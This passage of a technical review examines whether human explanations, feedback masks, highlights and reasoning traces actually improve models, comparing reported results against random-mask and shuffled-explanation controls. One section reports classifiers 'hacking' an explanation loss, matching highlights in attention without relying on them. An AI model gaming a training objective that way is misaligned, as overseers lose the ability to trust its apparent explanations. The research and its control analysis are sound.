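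*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* makes this point with a theorem about two features, one valid and one a shortcut. Instead of a neural network, the theorem uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions. Each feature has a length scale, the distance it must move before the output changes much. The researchers assume the best case for a gradient penalty, in which the derivative with respect to the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point. They find that shifting the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to

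$$\delta\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha/\beta$ is the average inverse squared length scale under the prior. The only way to make this small is to choose a prior that favours very smooth functions. The same prior applies to the valid feature, so the model also responds less to the evidence it should use. The proof involves approximations and ignores the signs of some coefficients, so it is better read as an argument about scaling than as a strict bound.

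The researchers reach a similar conclusion for a small neural network. Even if the gradients on the shortcut are zero at the training points, the output can still change in proportion to the squared size of the network's weights. Weight decay, the standard term that keeps weights small, limits that change.

They illustrate this with points in a plane, where the network should use the horizontal position and ignore the vertical one. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran vertically at each training point but bent between the points, and strong weight decay straightened it.

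The penalty can also smooth the network directly, since shrinking every gradient also shrinks the marked ones. On the half-image decoys, it made the network insensitive to almost everything. After training with the penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but that was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. With a method that perturbs the marked pixels instead, the decoy's typical gradient was 6.7, about 2,900 times larger, but only 5% of the digit's.

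### Perturbing the marked pixels

The alternative in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* is to change the marked pixels during training and require the same answer. With mask $m$, loss $\ell$ and a limit $\kappa$ on the change to each pixel, the added term is proportional to

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\;\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication by the mask, which limits the change to marked pixels. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise, the second searches for the most damaging change in seven gradient steps, and the third computes an upper bound by passing a range of values for each pixel through the network. A second theorem shows why this approach needs less smoothing. The better training covers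 the possible values of the shortcut, the less the output can change, whatever the length scale.

The method has trouble when many marked features reveal the label. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals it with noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, a linear model gives them a combined weight of

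$$\frac{D}{D+K}$$

With $K=10$, this is 9% for one irrelevant feature, 62% for 16 and 98% for 392. The noise in many features averages out, so together they remain a reliable shortcut.

The researchers therefore combined perturbation with a gradient penalty. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly in the test group where the model does worst, averaged over three runs.

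| Training | Half-image decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The combination did far better than either part alone on the decoys, where half the image is irrelevant. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, the gradient penalty lowered overall accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, as expected from too much smoothing, while the worst-case search lowered it only to 93.8%.

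The networks seem to have kept using the coloured patches despite the lesion results. When the researchers painted over the patches in benign test images, the accuracy of networks trained with the worst-case search fell from 99.0% to 62.2% on those images, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

With random masks, this method would become training with noise or worst-case changes anywhere in the image, so the matching control is to perturb the whole image without feedback. The comparison does not include this control. This matters most for the plant leaves, where even random noise on the marked background added almost 10 points. The researchers suggest that the background cues were unstable and vanished with simple perturbations. If so, noise across the whole image might have removed them too.

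### Penalising gradients in a neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training image. They call their method "robustly right for the right reasons", or R⁴. The penalty is

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

The quantity $\delta^*$ is the largest gradient on the marked pixels that any change to those pixels within a small neighbourhood can produce. Moving the marked pixels a distance $r$ within that neighbourhood therefore changes the output by at most $\delta^* r$. In the cosine example, the derivative reaches $2\pi$ between the training points, so a large enough neighbourhood would expose the shortcut.

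Three versions approximate the maximum. Rand-R⁴ samples random changes, Adv-R⁴ searches for a bad one, and Cert-R⁴ computes an upper bound. The printed formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image, not how large it is. A linear model that relied entirely on the shortcut would then incur no penalty, so the code presumably differs.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations. The decoy digits come from DecoyMNIST, and the decoy skin images have a coloured corner patch that plays the same role as the grey square.

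| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | ISIC lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Perturbation and gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R⁴ | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
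| Adv-R⁴ | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R⁴ | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Cert-R⁴ is best on three of the four datasets, although some spreads are large. It also depends heavily on the choice of network, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers added or removed layers.

To measure how selective each method was, Ghitu and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much the input gradient can vary when a region's pixels change slightly. Lower values mean a smoother response.

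| Training | Corner patch | Rest of digit image | Patch beside lesion | Rest of lesion image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 497 | 332 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| Cert-R⁴ | 0.9 | 39.4 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

On the lesion images, the gradient penalty reduced the value by a factor of more than 200 both on the patch and everywhere else. The researchers conclude that the network learned poorly from every region. Its average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Cert-R⁴ was highly selective on the digits, but it did not smooth either region of the lesion images, so this measure does not explain why its accuracy improved there.

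### Weight decay as a hidden control

The most revealing result is in an appendix, where Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks and kept every other setting fixed. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any of the methods that used weight decay. On the digits, changing the weight decay quickly lowered accuracy for the older methods, but changing the share of images with masks made no difference.

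The researchers suspect that in many earlier methods weight decay is either the main source of robustness to shortcuts or at least indispensable. They describe the uncorrected model in the first table above as trained without any regularisation, so the gradient penalty's gain of 63 points on the digits combines the effects of the masks and of weight decay. The mask shares went down to zero, where a gradient penalty has nothing to act on. If the older methods' accuracy stayed level even there, weight decay alone produced the entire gain. According to the linear example, small weights should also discourage shortcuts like the 16-pixel patch.

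By contrast, Cert-R⁴ needed no weight decay on the digits, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks at all. This rules out weight decay as the source of its gain, but only a test with random masks could rule out smoothing by the penalty itself.

### Reducing the quality and quantity of masks

One check replaces all the feedback at once with random feedback. Another degrades the feedback in steps and plots accuracy at each step. If a method uses the feedback, its accuracy should eventually fall as the feedback gets worse.

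Missing masks and wrong masks test different things. Suppose a share $q$ of the images have correct masks, and write $G_s$ for the average sum of squared gradients on the shortcut. If the other images have no mask, the average penalty on the shortcut is $\lambda q G_s$. If they have random marks instead, it is

$$\lambda\big(q+(1-q)\,p\big)\,G_s$$

and the rest of the image also receives an average penalty of strength $\lambda(1-q)p$. As $q$ falls to zero, the curve for missing masks ends at the empty-mask control, and the curve for wrong masks ends at the random-mask control. The gap between the curves shows what worthless marks do.

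The curve can be flat even if the masks are useful. With 20% of the masks, a $\lambda$ five times as large penalizes the shortcut about as much as the full set did, and a network that learns to ignore grey squares in some images will probably ignore them in others. The most informative part of the curve is therefore its end, where no correct masks remain.

In their main tests of how many masks are needed, Ghitu and colleagues found that 20% of the masks were enough for R⁴. Cert-R⁴ lost less than 10% of its accuracy even when they removed training images along with the masks. With the number of images fixed, the ordinary gradient penalty got worse rapidly as masks became scarcer. But after the appendix result, they had chosen to reduce weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so a network trained with 20% of the masks also had only 20% of the weight decay. The decline may therefore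 reflect the weaker weight decay, and the curve does not isolate the value of the masks. Cert-R⁴ used no weight decay, so its curve does not have this problem.

For quality, they tested R⁴ with four kinds of damaged masks:

- Dilation enlarges the mask so that it also covers valid evidence. It did the most harm.
- A shift moves the mask slightly, leaving some overlap with the shortcut. It lowered accuracy, especially on the decoy skin images, where the patches are larger.
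- Misposition puts the mask far away from the shortcut. It also lowered accuracy, but its effect was partly offset.
- Shrinking makes the mask smaller. It had almost no effect.

Ghitu and colleagues conclude that annotators should prioritise the quality of masks over their number. The order of the results also suggests that smoothing played some part. An enlarged mask still covers the whole shortcut, while a mispositioned one misses it, so a method that worked only by suppressing the shortcut should do worst with mispositioned masks. The researchers attribute the milder effect of misposition to high gradients where those masks landed. If penalising those gradients helped, the benefit did not depend on marking the shortcut. Misposition comes closest to the arbitrary-mask control, but the mispositioned masks may also have covered valid evidence, which would hide part of any gain.

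Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, reduced annotation on ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Their marks are bounding boxes, which are cheaper to draw than exact outlines. Their preferred loss, the Energy loss, rewards the share of positive attribution $A^+$ that falls inside the box $M$:

$$-\frac{\sum_d M_d\,A_d^+}{\sum_d A_d^+}$$

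With boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score for classification fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference with the Energy loss, but clearly worsened the results with a loss that rewards filling the whole box.

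These curves measure whether attributions fall inside the boxes, and the Energy loss trains the network to put them there. They show that a few rough boxes are enough to change the explanations, but not that the boxes improve the network's predictions. In most configurations, classification got somewhat worse as localisation improved.

### The same training data with opposite marks

A smaller experiment by Rao and colleagues is more informative about the content of the marks. It uses Waterbirds-100, a set of artificial images. In the training images, every landbird appears on a land background and every waterbird on a water background, while in the test images birds appear on either. The researchers marked 1% of the training images and trained the network for two tasks. They marked the inside of the bounding box as relevant for classifying the bird, and the outside as relevant for classifying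 the background.

Bird and background always match in training, so the two tasks have the same images and labels and differ only in their marks. The uncorrected model's accuracy on waterbirds on land was 43.4% for the bird task and 56.6% for the background task, which add up to 100%, as they should if the same networks produced both.

The results therefore show how opposite marks change the answers to the same test images:

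| Marked as relevant | Waterbirds on land classified as "water" (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (uncorrected) | 43.4 |
| Bird | 56.1 |
| Background | 37.2 |

For someone who wants to classify birds, marking the background is inverted feedback. It lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, while marking the bird raised it by 12.7. General smoothing cannot explain why the two kinds of marks had opposite effects. In effect, Rao and colleagues' method passes a sanity check, though they do not present the result as one. The averages come from four runs with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, so the 18.9-point difference between bird and background marks is clear. Tuning the settings separately for each task, if the researchers did so, could account for a little of it.

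The normalisation argument also applies here. With random boxes, the average Energy loss would be the same for every network, so the boxes should not produce the smoothing that random marks produce with an ordinary gradient penalty. This prediction would be easy to test.

### Correct masks without an explanation penalty

A method can also pass every test that uses wrong masks and still gain nothing from its explanation penalty, because the same masks might be just as useful in a simpler method. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *Where Not to Learn*. Their method divides an image into 50 regions, searches for a small set that supports the prediction, and then penalises influential regions outside the marked object.

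Their two controls use the same correct masks, but only to edit the training images. One sometimes replaces the background with a uniform colour, and the other pastes the object onto a background from another image. The table gives accuracy in percent on two photograph datasets, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Fine-tuning only | Background removed | Background swapped | Explanation penalty |
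|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The explanation penalty is best in three of the six comparisons. Averaged over all six, it gains 4.5 points over fine-tuning, and removing backgrounds gains 3.5. Removing backgrounds, the simpler method, therefore achieves 78% of the penalty's gain, or 47% without the unusual result for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench.

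In that case, fine-tuning reached only 41.2%. An input-gradient penalty, two GradCAM methods, the new explanation penalty and both editing methods all scored between 55.3% and 56.3%. Such different methods probably did not improve accuracy by about the same amount because of their particular attributions. The masks may have helped them all equally, or fine-tuning may have gone badly in a way that almost any regulariser would have fixed. A comparison with random masks would distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not run one and left noisy marks to future work.

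They also tried the method on a multimodal language model that operates Android apps by clicking on the screen. The marks are boxes around the correct button. The model clicked correctly 84.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2% after image editing with the boxes, 87.7% after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks, and 89.2% with the explanation penalty. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would mean 55, 56, 57 and 58 correct clicks. Differences of one click, with one training run per method, are too small to rank the methods.

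### Pixel brightness as a mask

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest among these studies to testing a worthless mask. Its method trains a second network to produce masks, then trains the classifier so that its GradCAM map matches them. To test whether the learned masks matter, the researchers replaced them with masks from a general segmentation model and with the brightness of each pixel. Brightness may follow the outline of an object, but it contains no judgement about which parts are relevant.

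Accuracy on four photograph datasets, in percent:

| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Segmentation model | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Brightness reproduces 99% of the gain from learned masks on VOC2007, but it lowers accuracy on the other three datasets, and on SUN09 the learned masks beat it by 2.4 points. The VOC2007 result is therefore not enough to conclude that the content of the masks is irrelevant. The match there could easily be chance, because the gain is just 1.3 points and the table gives no standard deviations. Hong and colleagues write that both substitutes improve on training without masks, but in these figures the segmentation masks never do, and brightness does only on VOC2007.

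## Highlighted words and written explanations in language models

For text, a feedback mask is a set of highlighted words. Someone who labels a film review as positive might highlight "wonderful" and "moving", and training then encourages the classifier to rely on those words. People can also explain their reasons in sentences, which may mention things that are not in the input. Researchers have compared real written explanations with worthless ones several times, and the real ones usually worked better. The main studies of highlights compare the corrected model only with an uncorrected one.

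### Highlights without a control

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, asked whether highlights help a classifier on new kinds of text. They trained BigBird, a language model that can handle long documents, to tell positive from negative reviews in SST, a set of short film reviews. They then tested it on longer film reviews and on reviews of Amazon products and Yelp restaurants. In the version that worked best on reviews, the loss is

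$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert \hat r_t-r_t\rvert$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is highlighted and 0 otherwise, and $\hat r_t$ is the network's attribution for that word, between 0 and 1. The attributions came either from the input multiplied by its gradient or from the last layer's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the layer combines information.

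Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Attribution | Source of highlights | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None (uncorrected) | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| Gradient | Each review | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |
| Gradient | Word list | 94.53 | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 |
| Attention | Each review | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 |
| Attention | Word list | 94.42 | 91.73 | 94.65 | 94.33 |

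Highlights made no clear difference on SST, but accuracy rose on the other three datasets. The gain was largest and least certain on the long film reviews. With attention, accuracy there rose by 6.3 points, but the uncorrected model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over its three runs.

Joshi and colleagues did not train any model on random, shuffled or inverted highlights. The "Random" row in some of their tables refers to choosing at random which reviews to annotate, not which words to highlight.

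The formula gives some idea of what random highlights would do. If a program highlights each word with probability $p$ and redraws the highlights in every epoch, the average penalty on a word with attribution $\hat r$ is

$$p\,(1-\hat r)+(1-p)\,\hat r \;=\; p+(1-2p)\,\hat r$$

When $p$ is below one half, this pushes every attribution towards zero with a strength of $1-2p$. Highlights cover about 46% of the words in SST, so the strength would be only 0.08, and the random arm should end up close to the uncorrected model. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, highlights cover about 21% of the words. The strength would then be 0.58, and random highlights might well change accuracy on their own. The control is most needed on e-SNLI, because the same penalty with real highlights raised the F1 score on a new set of sentence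 pairs from 46.2% to 52.4%.

The word list in the table is the nearest thing to a control. Joshi and colleagues combined two sentiment dictionaries with about 170,000 words and phrases and highlighted every match, so nobody had to look at the training reviews. With gradients, the list reproduced between 82% and 106% of the gain on the three new datasets. Like the shuffled masks on the decoy digits, it keeps general information, in this case about which words express opinions, but loses whatever was specific to each example. The specific information seems to have added little. The highlights for each review also came from people only indirectly. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), people rated the sentiment of separate phrases, and a program converted their ratings into highlights.

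More highlights did not reliably help either. Accuracy on the long film reviews was 89.8% with no highlights, 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the training reviews, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50%, and 95.5% with all of them. Much of this variation is probably noise, since highlighting half the reviews is unlikely to add nothing if highlighting all of them adds about 6 points.

Joshi and colleagues also timed online workers and estimated that half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews out of a training set of 1,000, helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615 new reviews. If 16 highlighted reviews can help that much, some of the benefit may come from the extra loss term, regardless of which words the workers highlight. Highlighting random words in the same 16 reviews would have tested this with little extra work.

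In one experiment, correctly marking words as irrelevant had the opposite of the intended effect. Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag any post that names a group, so the researchers marked words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as irrelevant. They then measured how far each group's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate. Four of the five versions of the penalty increased this difference, on average, on all three datasets. The fifth version reduced it. This version requires only that relevant words have higher attributions than irrelevant ones and does not prescribe a value for each word.

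### Matching the highlights without relying on them

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a very similar experiment on film reviews with 15 runs per arm instead of three. They also checked whether the corrected classifiers relied more on the highlighted words, using DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through the whole network. DecompX was not used in training.

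They penalised three kinds of attribution in separate runs: the attention weights of the last layer, attention rollout (which combines the weights of all layers), and the input multiplied by its gradient. In further runs, they forced the penalty down to nearly the lowest value that training could reach, even if classification got worse.

The agreement scores in the table give the chance, in percent, that a highlighted word has a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one. Random attributions would score 50.

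| Training | F1, long film reviews | F1, Yelp | Agreement, penalised attribution | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 91.0 | 94.4 | 35.6 (attention), 27.9 (rollout), 50.7 (gradient) | 57.5 |
| Attention penalty | 93.1 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 57.8 |
| Rollout penalty | 92.7 | 94.8 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.1 | 94.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Attention penalty, forced down | 90.6 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 56.8 |
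| Rollout penalty, forced down | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Gradient penalty, forced down | 75.8 | 89.0 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

With more runs, the gain from the attention penalty on long film reviews shrinks to 2.1 points (95% interval about −0.6 to 4.8). Ferreira and colleagues point out that the averages depend heavily on a few very bad runs, which were less common with the penalty.

The attention penalty made the attention weights agree with the highlights, but the DecompX score hardly changed. By the last layer, the network has mixed information from the whole sentence into every position, so it can attend to the highlighted positions and still use the other words. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss.

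The rollout penalty barely changed even the rollout attributions, yet its gain on the long film reviews was 1.7 points, almost as large as the attention penalty's. This gain is uncertain too, but if it is real, it is very unlikely to come from the model following the highlights.

Measured with DecompX, the network's reliance on the highlighted words clearly increased only when the researchers forced the rollout or gradient penalty down. Both of these versions did worse than the uncorrected model on every dataset. A milder push might still help, since the forced versions leave the network little freedom to learn anything else. But greater reliance on the highlighted words does not explain the gains that Ferreira and colleagues observed. Their main experiments did not test random highlights, so the gains may not depend on real ones.

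Kamp and colleagues used highlights to train the last layer's attention in four small language models, on 14 versions of six text datasets. The average score rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as one would expect if highlights made no difference. In 10 combinations, the improvement was consistent over three runs. The largest improvement was 14%, for BERT, an older language model, at recognising arguments on topics missing from its training data.

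ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, got its worst result on one of the tasks that should have been ideal for the method. The model had to decide whether a sentence contained an adverb phrase, and the highlight was the phrase itself. When several people had highlighted the same post, Kamp and colleagues found that using every word anyone had marked mostly worked better than using only the words everyone had marked. The disputed words may contain useful information, but the size of the masks may also matter, and the main experiments do not include random masks of the same two sizes to test this.

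### Explanations in a prompt

A large language model can use written explanations in its prompt without any training. The weights stay the same and there is no extra loss term, so smoothing cannot explain a gain. But an explanation also makes the prompt longer and adds vocabulary from the task, and either might help even if the explanation makes no sense.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* They took questions from 40 difficult tasks and wrote explanations of the answers. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, with the explanation after the answer. The controls replaced it with one of the following:

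- the same explanation with its words in scrambled order, which keeps the vocabulary and length
- the explanation of another example from the same task, which keeps the topic and style
- a true statement about the example that does not explain the answer

Real explanations did better than these controls, so the benefit depended on the link between an example and its own explanation. Only the largest models benefited, and the average gain was modest. The gain was much larger when the researchers rewrote the explanations and kept the versions that did best on a small validation set. Part of that larger gain could come from the selection itself, although choosing examples and explanations together worked better than choosing examples alone.

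The result does not hold everywhere, since swapped explanations had mixed effects in the 2026 study of in-context learning described earlier.

### Training on written explanations

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) distinguishes two ways explanations can help training. They can supply information missing from both the input and the model's stored knowledge, or they can specify the task more fully. Random text does neither, so any benefit from it must come from something else, such as regularisation.

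The most thorough set of controls comes from a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put an agent in a simulated room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the one that was unique in a single property, such as colour or texture. The simulation also generated short explanations from templates, which described the object in front of the agent and, after each choice, gave the reason it was right or wrong. The agent had to predict these explanations as an extra output, but it received none in the test.

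Agents with explanations learned to solve the task more than 90% of the time. Without them, agents learned only part of the task in a two-dimensional room and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one.

Lampinen and colleagues tried giving the agent explanations that were true of something in the room but unrelated to what it had just done. These still helped in the basic task, though learning was much slower. They did not help in a harder task where the agent had to run small experiments to find out which property mattered. The researchers also tried explanations chosen at random from all those that could occur in any room, and these never helped. Because the program kept drawing new ones, the random explanations resemble redrawn random masks.

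An extra task did not replace the explanations either. In the two-dimensional room, every agent also had to reconstruct the image it received, which involves far more information than a sentence, but the agents without explanations still did badly. The comparison with explanations unrelated to the agent's behaviour has a weakness, because those explanations appeared on about 10% of steps rather than at the moments when a real explanation would have been due.

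The study also trained agents on a version of the task in which the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three properties was enough to earn the reward. Some agents received explanations that mentioned only one of these properties, and the property differed between groups. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations mostly chose by colour, while the others chose by the property in their explanations more than 85% of the time. As with the opposite marks on Waterbirds-100, regularisation cannot explain why different explanations led to different choices. However, the networks were small and had to learn the template sentences from scratch, and each arm had only a few runs.

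*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) describes a more direct test for language models. The researchers trained BART to give both an answer and an explanation on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. They also trained it with shuffled explanations, which should still make it more robust to shortcuts if the benefit is only regularisation. The shuffled explanations made it less robust than real ones did. "Positive" explanations generally worked better than "negative" ones. Because the two types differ in length, the researchers also cut the longer explanations to the same maximum length. They suggest that relevance to the correct answer may matter too.

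The helpful random word sequences of Shah and colleagues are a possible exception to this pattern, though they shared vocabulary with the real explanations.

*Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the loop in which a person corrects a model's explanation. The task is to decide whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. One model writes an explanation as a graph of causes and effects. A second model receives the graph with a message about its faults, such as repeated parts, and writes a corrected version. A classifier then uses the text of the graph.

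| Input to the classifier | ATOMIC accuracy (%) | SNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No graph | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Uncorrected graph | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| Corrected graph | 79.5 | 83.1 |

The uncorrected graph is a useful control because it also adds text. It accounts for 0.5 of the 1.2 points gained on ATOMIC and 0.5 of the 1.5 on SNLI. The rest comes from correcting the graph, but not necessarily from the messages. Madaan and colleagues trained the second model to reproduce cleaner graphs from a generator that had extra information about each problem, so it could have learned to write better graphs while ignoring the messages. Giving it blank or mismatched messages would test this. The messages came from a simple rule that detects repetition, because people found the graphs tiring to check.

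### Reasoning text written by models

Much of the explanatory text in current training comes from other models. A developer asks a strong model to solve problems step by step and trains a weaker one on the resulting text, called reasoning traces. These traces are not human corrections, since nobody has looked at the weaker model's mistakes and told it what to use or ignore. But researchers can easily corrupt large numbers of traces, so they can separate the effects of correctness, order and relevance to the problem.

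Even undamaged traces do not always help. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on 18 datasets. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote reasoning for 20,000 examples, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to the correct answer. Training with this reasoning, rather than on answers alone, raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. Harder tasks tended to benefit more. Several other models also did worse with reasoning on some of the tasks.

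The comparison with answer-only training does not establish why training on reasoning improves results in mathematics. A model trained on reasoning writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it performs more computation on each problem. The steps might help because they are correct, or because any steps of a suitable form allow this extra computation.

Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes. They trained small networks from scratch to find a path, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each step in an A* trace is either valid or invalid. Training on correct traces worked much better than training on solutions alone. They then trained networks on mazes paired with unrelated traces. Accuracy stayed about the same, and was higher on some new types of maze. Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes found a valid path after an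 invalid trace.

The traces failed by the standard of this kind of check. They raised accuracy, but not because each trace matched its maze. However, each swapped trace was still a coherent search of some maze, with the usual format and vocabulary, so the swapped traces are like shuffled masks and may still have taught the network something about mazes in general.

Li and colleagues (2025) damaged traces in other ways in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Training on solutions with wrong final answers gave accuracy only 3.2% lower than training on correct ones. Changing numbers at random or removing words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", also did little harm. Deleting or shuffling steps did much more harm.

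Both results suggest that a trace can have wrong content and still be useful if it keeps its structure. Neither result necessarily applies to other models, since one study used small networks with no earlier training and the other used a large model that could already do mathematics. But they do show that a control needs a more specific description than "random feedback". If Li and colleagues had only changed the numbers, they might have concluded that the traces hardly mattered, and if they had only shuffled the steps, they might have concluded the opposite. The same applies to human explanations, where scrambling the words tests whether an explanation has to make sense, and swapping it with one from another example tests whether it has to fit the example.

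### The same check on different base models

The effect of explanations can also depend on what a model learned before the experiment. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained two language models to give an answer with an explanation and tested them on 19 new datasets. OLMo-7B improved almost steadily with more training examples that included explanations. T5-Large changed much less, probably because its earlier training had already included similar tasks. Researchers who tested only T5-Large could have concluded that adding such examples barely helps.

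*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally rewards a language model for each correct answer. When the researchers gave out rewards at random instead, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, still rose by 21.4 points, or 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. The researchers trace the effect to a step in the training algorithm that limits how much the model can change at once. With random rewards, this step tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, which works well for it, and it did so more often as training went on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect to the Qwen model having already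 seen many of the test problems. Given the first part of a MATH-500 question, the model could often complete the rest word for word, and on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who ran the check only on Qwen would have concluded that correct rewards contribute little, while results from Llama alone could have suggested that they are essential.

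## Human judgements about a model's internal features

A person can also correct a network by judging which parts of its internal representation, rather than which words or pixels, are irrelevant to the task. Researchers then remove those parts or stop training from strengthening them. The matching sanity check does the same to parts the person did not choose.

Sparse autoencoders are one way to find parts that a person can judge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the numbers it computes at some layer, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

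$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is an internal feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active it is on input $x$. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns. Setting $f_i(x)$ to zero removes, or ablates, the feature.

To build a concept vector, a person first chooses a concept and collects examples with and without it, such as photographs with and without a ruler. A program then finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups.

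### SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction method called SHIFT and tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

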